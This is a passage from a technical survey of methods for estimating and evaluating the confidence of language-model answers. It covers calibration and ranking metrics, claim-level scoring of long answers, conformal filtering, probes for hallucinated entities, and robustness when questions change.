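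Reweighting also penalizes models whose stated confidence matches their overall accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9 has an ECE of 0, but reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 60% raises this to 0.3. The original ECE therefore also matters to an operator who will use the model at its real accuracy.

The same problem arises when each signal is scored on a different set of answers. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.335, compared with 0.104 for the probability of the whole output. Accuracy was 65.1% for the answers with stated confidence and 69.0% for those scored by output probability. This difference explains little of the gap in ECE, because stated confidence averaged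 98.8% and its ECE would still be about 0.30 at the higher accuracy. Output probability also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.838 compared with 0.548.

The ECE of 0.104 is also hard to interpret because Hobelsberger and colleagues converted log probabilities to a scale from 0 to 1 using the lowest and near-highest values in the test set. The same answer could therefore get a different score in another test set.

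They also multiplied the uncertainty from token probabilities by the disagreement among ten samples. The extra samples added little for ranking this model's answers, since the hybrid score raised AUROC over output probability alone by at most 0.014 on three question sets and lowered it to 0.786 on GSM8K.

### Scores with only a few values

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B judged whether 872 film-review sentences were positive or negative and stated its confidence in each answer. It used only eight different confidence values, and gave 95% for more than half of the answers. An operator could withhold the least confident 23.6% of answers, leaving the rest 97.9% accurate, or withhold 39.7%, leaving the rest 98.7% accurate, but no threshold would withhold a share between those two.

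Scores like these can distort the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the share of answers withheld, with a larger area being better. Researchers often join the points with straight lines, and by convention accuracy is 1 when every answer is withheld. Scorer A from the opening example gives every answer a score of 0.6, and 60% of the answers are right. Its curve therefore has only two points, an accuracy of 0.6 with nothing withheld and 1 with everything withheld. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.8. A stepwise curve stays at 0.6 until everything is withheld, which gives an area of 0.6, the same as withholding answers at random.

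The table shows averages for Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. Cost is the number of tokens processed, relative to asking only for the label.

| | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 2.3 |
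| Mean of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 1.0 |

Sampling agreement ranks first when the curve is drawn with straight lines and last when it is drawn with steps. Four samples allow very few different scores, so a large share of the answers tie at the top and the final line up to 1 is long. The stepwise curve can be too strict, because an operator may also withhold a random part of a tied group. For scorer B, which separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, steps give 0.84, straight lines give 0.92, and random selection within ties gives about 0.91. AUROC doesn't require a choice between steps and lines because it counts ties as half, and agreement ranks last on that measure too. This result comes from four samples and short labels, and more samples would give finer scores.

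The same study proposes a way to get finer scores from stated confidence. When a model writes "95", it has also given probabilities to other digits in both places. The method replaces each digit with its average under those probabilities:

$$s = \frac{1}{100}\left(\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2=d)\right)$$

Here $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit. If the model gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the first sum is 87. If the units digit has an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, the second sum is 4, and the score is 0.91. The calculation is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit are conditional on the tens digit the model wrote.

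On the film reviews, this method produced 630 different scores instead of eight, and withholding 28.1% of the answers was enough to reach 98% accuracy on the rest. The average stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, slightly above the result for the mean of four stated numbers, with a quarter of the computation. But AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. The method mainly gives an operator more thresholds to choose from, and it works only where the service returns token probabilities.

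### Different tasks, different winners

Even when the signals are compared on the same answers, the best one depends on the task. Ren and colleagues tested their 27 methods on three medical datasets with Llama-3.1. They also tested the methods that don't require access to the model's internals with GPT-4.1. DDXPlus contains synthetic patient cases, MediTOD contains doctor–patient dialogues, and MedQA contains licensing-exam questions, given here without the answer options. The table gives the AUROC of the best method of each kind, first for Llama-3.1 and then for GPT-4.1.

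| | Token probabilities | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.593 / – | 0.652 / 0.622 | 0.670 / 0.682 |
| MediTOD | 0.560 / – | 0.628 / 0.593 | 0.636 / 0.628 |
| MedQA | 0.766 / – | 0.685 / 0.667 | 0.641 / 0.642 |

Stated confidence leads on the first two datasets and comes last on MedQA. Choosing the best method after seeing the results favours groups with more methods to choose from, and stated confidence had the fewest, with four. However, each dataset has 171 to 231 cases, so an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The lead of 0.670 over 0.652 could easily be chance, while the token-probability lead on MedQA is harder to attribute to chance.

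A long medical term can inflate a token score, as happened with the wrong diagnosis "Anticholinergic Toxicity". The model gave the first of the term's five tokens, "Ant", a low probability, but the other four were highly predictable after it, so the average came to 0.754.

Ren and colleagues also gave the models six different amounts of each patient's information, from 1% to 100%, and checked whether average confidence rose with average accuracy. For GPT-4.1 on DDXPlus, stated confidence had a correlation of 0.989 with accuracy across these levels, but its AUROC was only 0.682. It could track how much information the model had and still be mediocre at identifying wrong diagnoses. Their own method, MedConf, retrieves medical literature and checks which expected symptoms the patient has reported. It had the highest AUROC on all three datasets for both models, from 0.672 to 0.796, but it takes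 several steps and relies on outside evidence.

A model's wording can also be used to get a confidence score. Tao and colleagues used one prompt to get an answer, a numerical confidence estimate and natural hedges such as "probably" from each model, then had a second model judge how uncertain the text sounded. Across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice set, the scores based on wording generally had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than either the stated estimates or the token probabilities. They did well with small models partly because the second model assigned high uncertainty to responses that ignored the instructions, and many of those were wrong.

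### The four signals side by side

In this table, cost means computation beyond producing the answer, and "thin" marks evidence that comes from one study or only from small models.

| | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Output probabilities | Text only | Text only | Hidden states |
| Correctness labels | None, except to recalibrate | None, except to recalibrate | None, except to recalibrate | Hundreds to thousands; fewer if trained on disagreement |
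| Cost per answer | Almost none; one more pass for P(True) | A few tokens, or a second turn | Usually 4 to 20 more answers | Almost none after training |
| Calibration | Good in base models; often overconfident after preference training | Usually too high; thin for the largest 2026 models | Good in base models on short answers; varies with temperature and sample count | Often good on familiar questions, less reliable on new ones |
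| Discrimination | Often good for short answers in their original prompt; thin for final answers after long reasoning | Often weak, but best on two medical datasets (thin) | Best in the Qwen2.5 audit (thin); poor with four samples; misses repeated errors | Close to agreement in the audit (thin); few direct comparisons with all three other signals |

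## Scoring the claims in a long answer

In the comparisons so far, each answer had one score and one correctness label. That doesn't suit a biography with twenty facts, because a few may be wrong and the rest right. If each fact has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. A score of 0.36 would be well calibrated for the biography as a whole. But on average only one of the twenty facts would be wrong, and the reader couldn't tell from the score which one.

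Methods for short answers also work badly on long ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *LUQ* that almost any two long responses to the same question look alike when compared as wholes. Token probabilities can fail too. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, computed the length-normalized probability of whole biographies. Its correlation with the share of correct claims was only 0.03 for two Gemini models, but about 0.5 for two GPT models. Most methods for long answers therefore score one claim at a time.

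### Splitting, scoring and combining

The program first splits the answer into claims, each a single statement that someone could check. This is usually done by a language model prompted to write claims that make sense on their own, with names in place of "he" or "it". The program then scores each claim. It either combines the scores into one for the whole answer, or deletes the low-scoring claims and has a language model join the rest into a text.

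Suppose a model writes this short biography:

> Ferdinand de Lesseps was a French diplomat, born in Versailles in 1805. Trained as an engineer, he led the building of the Suez Canal. He later headed a failed attempt to dig a canal across Panama. He joined the Académie française and died in 1890.

The program asks for five fresh biographies and scores each claim by the share of them that support it. The scores are invented.

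| Claim about Lesseps | Score | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| He was a French diplomat | 1.0 | Yes |
| He was born in Versailles | 0.6 | Yes |
| He was born in 1805 | 0.8 | Yes |
| He trained as an engineer | 0.8 | No |
| He led the building of the Suez Canal | 1.0 | Yes |
| He headed a failed attempt at a canal in Panama | 0.8 | Yes |
| He joined the Académie française | 0.4 | Yes |
| He died in 1890 | 0.2 | No, in 1894 |

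The average score is 0.70, close to the 75% of claims that are correct. The minimum is 0.2, which indicates at least one doubtful claim but doesn't show how good the rest of the biography is. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the average was the best overall guide to the share of correct claims in an answer. Using the minimum instead lowered the correlation with that share by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

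Deleting claims below a threshold has a less regular effect:

| Threshold | Claims kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 100% |

A threshold of 0.5 removes the wrong year of death, but it also removes the true claim about membership of the Académie, which most short biographies would leave out. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes another true claim and lowers the accuracy. The engineering claim is a common misconception that appears in four of the five fresh biographies, so it stays until only two claims are left.

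### Four ways to use fresh samples

#### Support from whole responses

Let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be fresh responses to the same prompt and $s$ a claim from the original one. An entailment classifier gives the probability $p_e(y_j, s)$ that the response entails the claim and the probability $p_c(y_j, s)$ that it contradicts it. The rest goes to "neutral". LUQ uses only the first two:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{p_e(y_j, s)}{p_e(y_j, s) + p_c(y_j, s)}$$

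Zhang and colleagues first applied this to sentences, then to claims in a variant called LUQ-Atomic, which worked better. In the sentence version, one minus a biography's average score had a correlation of −0.85 with its factual accuracy for Gemini 1.0 Pro and −0.60 for GPT-4. These correlations compare whole biographies, so they show that the method can identify which people a model writes about accurately, but not that it can find the wrong claims within one biography. GPT-4 also declined to write about roughly 13% of the people, which probably removed many of the cases that are easiest to flag.

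Leaving out "neutral" inflates the score when a response doesn't mention the claim. If the classifier gives 0.02 to entailment, 0.01 to contradiction and 0.97 to neutral, the formula returns 0.67, as though the response supported the claim. Using $p_e$ alone gives 0.02. That may be why plain entailment had a higher AUROC than LUQ's ratio for every model and dataset that Bouchard and colleagues tested.

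#### Matching claim to claim

Entailment classifiers can struggle to compare a short claim with a text of several hundred words. The program can split the fresh responses as well and compare the claim with its closest match in each:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{s' \in \text{claims}(y_j)} p_e(s', s)$$

If each claim is matched against every claim in the fresh responses, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of claims per response. With 25 claims per response and ten fresh responses, matching takes 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons, while comparing each claim with whole responses takes 250. Bouchard and colleagues decided that matching claims took too much computation, so they tested matching only between sentences. This usually worked about as well as comparing sentences with whole responses on science and geography questions, but worse on biographies.

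#### Turning the claim into a question

Long-form semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests each claim outside the text it came from. A language model turns the claim into a question such as "When did Ferdinand de Lesseps die?", the original model answers it several times, and the program measures the spread of meanings among the answers. A related score is the average agreement $\eta$ between a reference answer $a_0$ and the other answers:

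$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(a_0, a_j)$$

This formula doesn't include the original claim. If the biography gives 1890 but the model answers "1894" every time, the score is still 1. The score then shows that the model can recall the right date, even though it wrote the wrong one in the biography.

#### Position in a graph

Graph scorers, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, pool the claims from all responses and remove duplicates. The program draws a line between a claim and a response whenever the response entails the claim. It then measures how central each claim is. With $n$ claims and $m$ responses, closeness centrality is

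$$c(s) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \ne s} \text{dist}(s, v)}$$

where the distance is the number of lines on the shortest path. A claim is one step from the responses that support it and two steps from any other claim in those responses.

If at least one claim appears in every response, the distances are easy to add up. Say that $k$ responses support claim $s$ and that $u$ claims never appear in the same response as $s$. Then

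$$c(s) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{m + 2(n-1) + 2(m-k) + 2u}$$

Most of the information is therefore in $k$, the number of supporting responses, which the simple method counts directly. The only addition is $u$, which lowers the score of claims that appear alongside unusual claims. If the five fresh biographies of Lesseps contained only the eight claims in the table and $u$ were 0, a claim with one supporter would score 19/27, or 0.70. The claims would rank the same as before, but their scores would span a narrower range.

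### Testing the sampling methods together

Bouchard and colleagues ran these methods on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. They used FactScore-Bio, with 500 prompts for biographies, and a new dataset of 400 prompts for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt they sampled ten fresh responses. A grading model marked each claim right or wrong by comparing it with the Wikipedia article on the subject.

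The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best variant of each method for each model. The cost columns come from the paper's formulas, with 25 claims in the long answer, ten fresh responses and six answers per question.

| | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Texts to generate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from whole responses | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 | 250 |
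| Graph of claims and responses | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 | 750 |
| Question for each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 | 125 |

A graph scorer came first in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but always by less than 0.01. Some of that small lead may come from choosing the best variant after seeing the results, since the graph method had five variants and the simple method had three. Plain entailment was best in all ten combinations by the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking. There is little reason to do the extra work of building the graph just to rank claims. Five fresh responses were nearly as good as ten, and the difference in AUROC was typically below 0.01.

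The question method needs the most texts, though many are only a few words long, and it ranks claims worst. Bouchard and colleagues attribute the poor ranking to the small size of the claims. From "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a model might produce the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She was also a comedian and a writer, so the answers vary even though none is wrong. A more exact question, "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues got better results with larger units that each held several facts. The formula also doesn't take the original claim into account, which may have hurt the method as well.

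All three methods did worse on science and geography than on biographies, probably because of the prompts. A request for "some facts" about a mountain gives the model more choice about what to include than a request for a biography does, so a new response may omit a true claim just because it lists other facts.

Scoring whole sentences saved computation but worked less well, with an AUROC of at most 0.72. Sentences contained about five claims on average, and one wrong claim made the whole sentence wrong.

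#### Calibration over claims

Atomic calibration, named after a 2025 paper led by Caiqi Zhang, measures calibration over single claims instead of whole answers. On biographies, plain entailment had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15. Its Brier score for GPT-4o was 0.19, worse than the 0.165 from giving every claim a confidence of 0.792, the model's accuracy. PageRank, one of the graph measures, had an ECE above 0.6 because it divides a total of 1 among all the claims and responses, so each claim gets a number close to 0. An operator has to recalibrate any of these scores to use it as a probability.

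Bouchard and colleagues also report that a threshold chosen on one dataset works almost as well on the other. They chose it to maximize F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of kept claims that are right) and recall (the share of right claims that the filter keeps). The result is weak evidence that the threshold transfers, because a filter that keeps every claim can have an equally high F1. In Llama 4's science and geography answers, 73.4% of the claims were right, so keeping everything gives a precision of 0.734, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.847. The thresholds tuned on that dataset reached 0.843 to 0.844.

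### Invented premises that every sample shares

Later claims in a long answer depend on earlier ones, because the model generates each claim based on the text before it. If it gets a person's profession wrong in the first sentence, it may invent a career to match. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which several sampled biographies contained much the same false story, but the model gave inconsistent answers when asked directly about the person's profession.

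Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification, combines support from fresh responses with direct questions. For each claim $c_i$, the model writes up to three questions and answers each of them several times without seeing the biography. The model then estimates what share $X$ of these answers contradicts the biography up to and including that claim. If $Q_i$ is the set of questions, the faithfulness of the claim is

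$$F(c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i} X(q, c_{\le i})$$

Unlike a score that only compares the answers with each other, this one falls when the model says "1894" in reply to the question but wrote "1890" in the biography. An unfaithful claim also casts doubt on later ones, with an effect that fades with distance:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\, e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

The paper then multiplies $W$ by the share $S$ of fresh responses that support the claim and calls the product uncertainty. The printed formula can't be right, because it would give a claim that no response supports an uncertainty of 0. The experiments presumably used a different formula.

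Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 people from the biography set and 50 topics from LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. The table gives the average AUROC.

| | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Closeness in a graph | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Support from whole responses | 0.833 | 0.723 |

The direct questions account for most of the gain. On the four models for which the paper reports the necessary figures, support alone averaged 0.825 on biographies, the version with questions but no fading influence 0.849, and the full method 0.856. Tracking how one false claim affects the next therefore added only 0.007. The questions also add a lot of computation. For GPT-4o, the 235 sampled biographies led to 31,299 answers, or about 133 per biography, and the method used about 47% more tokens than the graph method.

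Direct questions help catch details that the model made up to fit the rest of its answer. They don't help with the false claim that Lesseps trained as an engineer if the model repeats it when asked. Semantic entropy has the same limit on short answers.

### Scores that need no fresh responses

#### Claim-conditioned probability

A program can also score a claim from the token probabilities of the original answer. The difficulty is that many tokens are uncertain only because of their wording. Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks at the most probable alternatives at each position and uses an entailment classifier to sort them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that change the subject. The last kind drops out:

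$$\text{CCP}_t = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}$$

Suppose the model gave "led" a probability of 0.40 after "Lesseps", "directed" 0.35 and "oversaw" 0.15. All three words mean the same thing here, so the position scores 1 instead of 0.40. After "died in", the model gave "1890" a probability of 0.40, "1894" 0.30 and "Paris" 0.20. "Paris" would begin a different claim, so the score excludes it and is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or 0.57. The score for the whole claim is the product of its token scores, which is 0.57 if all the other tokens score 1.

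Claim-conditioned probability deals directly with the problem of wording, but it performs poorly on recent chat models. In tests by Fan and colleagues, its average AUROC was 0.651 on biographies and 0.533 on LongFact, compared with 0.620 and 0.552 for perplexity. Both methods use the probabilities of instruction-tuned models, and once such a model has given someone the wrong profession, details that fit that profession may become fairly probable.

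#### Stated confidence for each claim

The user can also ask the model how confident it is in each claim. Bouchard and colleagues found that these stated estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69 on biographies and 0.58 to 0.65 on science and geography. For most models, this is well below the AUROC from measuring how well fresh responses support each claim, but asking the model takes much less computation. On biographies, asking did about as well as the question method, which needs 176 extra texts.

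#### Probes for invented names and dates

Probes can score a long answer while the model is still writing it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity is a specific run of tokens, so the program doesn't have to wait for a complete claim and then work out which tokens the claim came from.

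To get training labels, the researchers had models write long answers on many topics, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two labels as invented. They trained a linear probe near the end of the network to score each token, and used the highest score among an entity's tokens as the entity's score. During training, they shifted the emphasis from single tokens to this highest score, because only part of a phrase may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the network's weights.

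The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench contains medical questions and MATH contains mathematics problems, and neither was in the training data.

| | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

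The advantage on long answers was similar for Llama-3.1-8B. It was less clear on short answers and mathematics, where the smaller model's linear probe was slightly worse than token entropy on TriviaQA (0.918 against 0.938) and about level with semantic entropy on MATH. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report better results with a small neural network instead of a linear probe, but their results table lists identical values for AUROC and accuracy, so at least one column is doubtful.

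The probes also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues tested each model's probe on answers from five models, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. The hidden states of a model processing another model's text can't contain the uncertainty of the model that generated it, so the probe must rely largely on information stored in its own model and on features of the text. An open model can therefore be used to check a commercial one, but this requires running the text through a second network.

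##### What the labels can support

Part of the probe's lead may come from the labels. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling system on paraphrased Wikipedia passages with deliberate errors. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If the labels had these error rates and the mistakes were random, even a perfect detector could not score an AUROC above about 0.83 against them, whatever the share of invented entities. The probes scored 0.87 and 0.90 on LongFact. Either the labels on real answers are better than this test suggests, or the probes have learned to reproduce some of the labelling system's mistakes. The second is plausible because the system may find no search results for a real but obscure person, and a probe can learn to flag obscure names. Semantic entropy was not trained on these labels, so it could not have learned their biases.

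The method has other limits. A false statement about real people and places, such as an account of a meeting that never took place, may contain no invented entity. Even the probe with adapters found only 72% of the invented entities on LongFact when it wrongly flagged 10% of the others. In a test on short questions, Obeso and colleagues estimate that reducing errors meaningfully meant giving up about half of the right answers.

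### Errors in splitting and marking

All these results depend on how well a program splits and marks the claims. Splitting seems to cause few problems on simple texts. Two members of Bouchard's team checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated the answer, 13 that made no sense without their context, and three omissions. Fan and colleagues mention a different problem. When a single claim gives both a birthplace and a year of birth, and the year is wrong, the filter deletes the correct birthplace too. We can learn little from either finding about legal or medical texts, where a claim often holds only under conditions stated several sentences earlier.

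Marking is less reliable. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader and had GPT-4o mark a sample again. The two models agreed on 89 to 92% of claims, but only 82 to 85% of sentences. Both models checked the claims against the same Wikipedia article, so their agreement can't reveal true claims that the article leaves out. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between automatic and human ratings of factual accuracy. This is stronger support for using the automatic ratings to compare biographies than for trusting the label on any single claim, because mistakes in both directions partly cancel out over a whole biography.

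A large number of claims can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Claims in one biography tend to be right or wrong together, so 10,000 claims from 400 biographies carry less information than 10,000 separate answers would.

### Deleting claims, with and without a guarantee

When Bouchard and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. In a biography with 18 true claims and 7 false ones, that means removing about six false claims, but also about seven true ones. The remaining text reads as confidently as before, and the reader can't see that anything is missing. Bouchard and colleagues' software therefore also shows the original answer and the scores.

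Deleting a claim can also leave behind others that depend on it. If a filter removes "He founded a bank in Lyon" but keeps "The bank failed in 1850", the rewritten text still implies the first claim, which may now be harder to check.

#### Conformal factuality

A threshold such as 0.5 doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto showed how to choose one that does, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from the errors on marked examples. Someone marks every claim in $n$ answers as right or wrong. For answer $i$, let $r_i$ be the highest score of any wrong claim, or 0 if there is none. Keeping only claims that score above $r_i$ leaves no errors in that answer. For the Lesseps biography, $r$ is 0.8.

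To keep the chance of any error in a new answer at or below $\alpha$, the program sorts the $r_i$ and takes as its threshold the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 marked answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. The new answer's $r$ is unknown, but if the answer comes from the same source as the others, its $r$ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest marked value, and when it is no larger, every claim above the threshold is right.

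The argument assumes that the answers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from one stream of questions satisfy this. An operator who grades biographies of famous people and then applies the threshold to biographies of obscure people has no guarantee. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over questions and could combine 99% for well-known people with 60% for the rest. It is also measured against the grader's labels, so if the grader accepts false claims, the filter will too.

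The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because the filter can delete every claim, and an empty answer contains no errors. A poor score leads to more deletions. A wrong claim that every sample repeats gets the top score of 1. If more than 10% of the marked answers contain such a claim, the threshold becomes 1 and the filter deletes everything.

### Training a model to mark its doubts

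A model can instead mention a doubtful topic and say that it is unsure. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains models to do this in two stages. To prepare the training data, GPT-4o splits the model's own answers into claims, checks them against outside sources and rewrites some of the false ones, so that "born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when she was born". In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on the reassembled answers teaches the model to express doubt. In the second, DPO teaches it where to do so, using rejected examples that express doubt about true claims and state false ones plainly.

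The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Mistral-7B before and after training. WildHallu contains topics from real conversations with chatbots.

| | Right | Wrong | Marked as uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 0 → 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 0 → 5.4 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 0 → 4.5 |

On biographies, where most of the model's claims were wrong, it lost about 5 true claims and 21 false ones. On LongFact, where most were right, it lost 6.6 true claims and 2.5 false ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves the amount of information, but they include the marked claims in that amount.

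They also tested whether the doubts were justified by putting each uncertain point to the model as a short question. On biographies, the model failed to answer 81% of these questions, so most of its doubts were justified. On LongFact it failed to answer 55%, so it could have answered nearly half of the points it claimed not to know. Asking the untrained model to say when it was unsure produced vaguer statements, such as having no detailed information about someone's early life. This raised accuracy on biographies only from 38.8% to 43.6%, compared with 65.4% after training.

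Human raters found the answers most helpful when the training examples had expressed doubt about 20% of the claims. At 60%, both helpfulness and fluency fell. All of these results come from two models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which made many more factual errors than current large models do. The LongFact results are probably the better guide to what a more accurate model would lose from such training.

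## What happens to each signal when the questions change

The conformal guarantee for deleting claims no longer holds when the new questions come from a different source than the marked questions. Anything else a builder fits in advance carries a similar risk. How much an operator loses depends on what the builder fitted and on whether the operator relies on the ranking of answers, the calibration of the scores or a fixed threshold.

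### Ranking, calibration and thresholds can fail separately

Suppose a scorer is well calibrated on questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, and a threshold keeps 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The operator then moves to harder questions, which the model gets right only 30% of the time, but the distribution of scores stays the same for right answers and for wrong answers. AUROC depends only on those two distributions, so it doesn't change. The threshold also keeps the same share of each group, but the error rate among the answers it keeps rises from 14% to 37% because a larger share of the model's answers are wrong.

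Calibration fails too. If the model's accuracy goes from $a$ to $a'$, the chance that an answer with score $s$ is right becomes $s'$, where

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}$$

An answer with a score of 0.8 now has only a 53% chance of being right. In practice the spreads usually change too, which can also make the ranking worse.

### What the builder fits

| Signal | What the builder fits | What can break on new questions |
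|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Nothing, or a temperature or recalibration curve | The temperature, the curve and any threshold |
| Stated confidence | Nothing, unless the model had special training in stating confidence | The effect of that training, any recalibration and any threshold |
| Sampling agreement | Nothing, though the operator chooses a temperature, a number of samples and a rule for matching answers | The matching rule, any recalibration and any threshold |
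| Probe | A weight for each number in the hidden state, the layer and often a recalibration curve | The ranking itself, the calibration and any threshold |

A signal that isn't fitted to any data can still do badly on new questions, because the model may be less accurate or more overconfident on them. But it has no fit to earlier questions that could fail to carry over. Stated confidence loses this advantage when the model is specially trained to give it. Models trained with CalibSFT or CALIBER had a much higher ECE on unfamiliar question sets.

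Most research on changed questions is about probes. It uses stated confidence and sampling agreement mainly as baselines, so there is less evidence on how each kind of change affects them.

### New wording

Small changes to a question or the text before it usually do little harm to confidence scores. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 methods with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA and GSM8K, adding one or two typos to a question or putting three earlier questions and answers before it. Most methods ranked answers about as well as they did without the changes. Earlier questions of the same kind sometimes improved the token-probability methods, perhaps because they served as examples.

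An instruction to answer confidently did more damage. With GPT-4o-mini, it hurt token-probability methods most, while methods based on agreement between samples held up better. The GPT-4o-mini instruction came from an automated search for harmful prompts, so this test is closer to an attack than to ordinary rewording.

Xia and colleagues measured how much a confidence score changes when the instructions change but the answer keeps its meaning. Their robustness measure is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores across prompts, averaged over questions. Most of the ten methods they tested on 11 models were highly robust by this measure. Even so, the remaining variation can matter to an operator who withholds answers below a threshold. If every answer scores 0.70 under one prompt and 0.80 under another, robustness is 0.95, but a threshold of 0.75 would withhold every answer under the first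 prompt and none under the second. They left out sampling agreement because their measures compare several responses.

These prompts all made the same request in different words. Changing the request itself, as Kim and Kang did, can move token scores far more.

### New topics

A probe trained on general trivia can work on other kinds of factual question. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state at the last token of each TriviaQA question, before the model answered. They averaged these states separately over the questions the model got right and those it got wrong, and used the difference as a direction:

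$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along $w$. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text produced by a separate OpenAI model, which contain no information about the model that answers the question. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the range of AUROC across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

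| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Text classifier from trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
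| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text classifier was better for five of the six models on trivia, but the direction was better for all six on questions about people and cities. The hidden states therefore contained information about the model's own knowledge that the text of the question did not, and that information carried over to new subjects. About 160 questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of more than 48,000.

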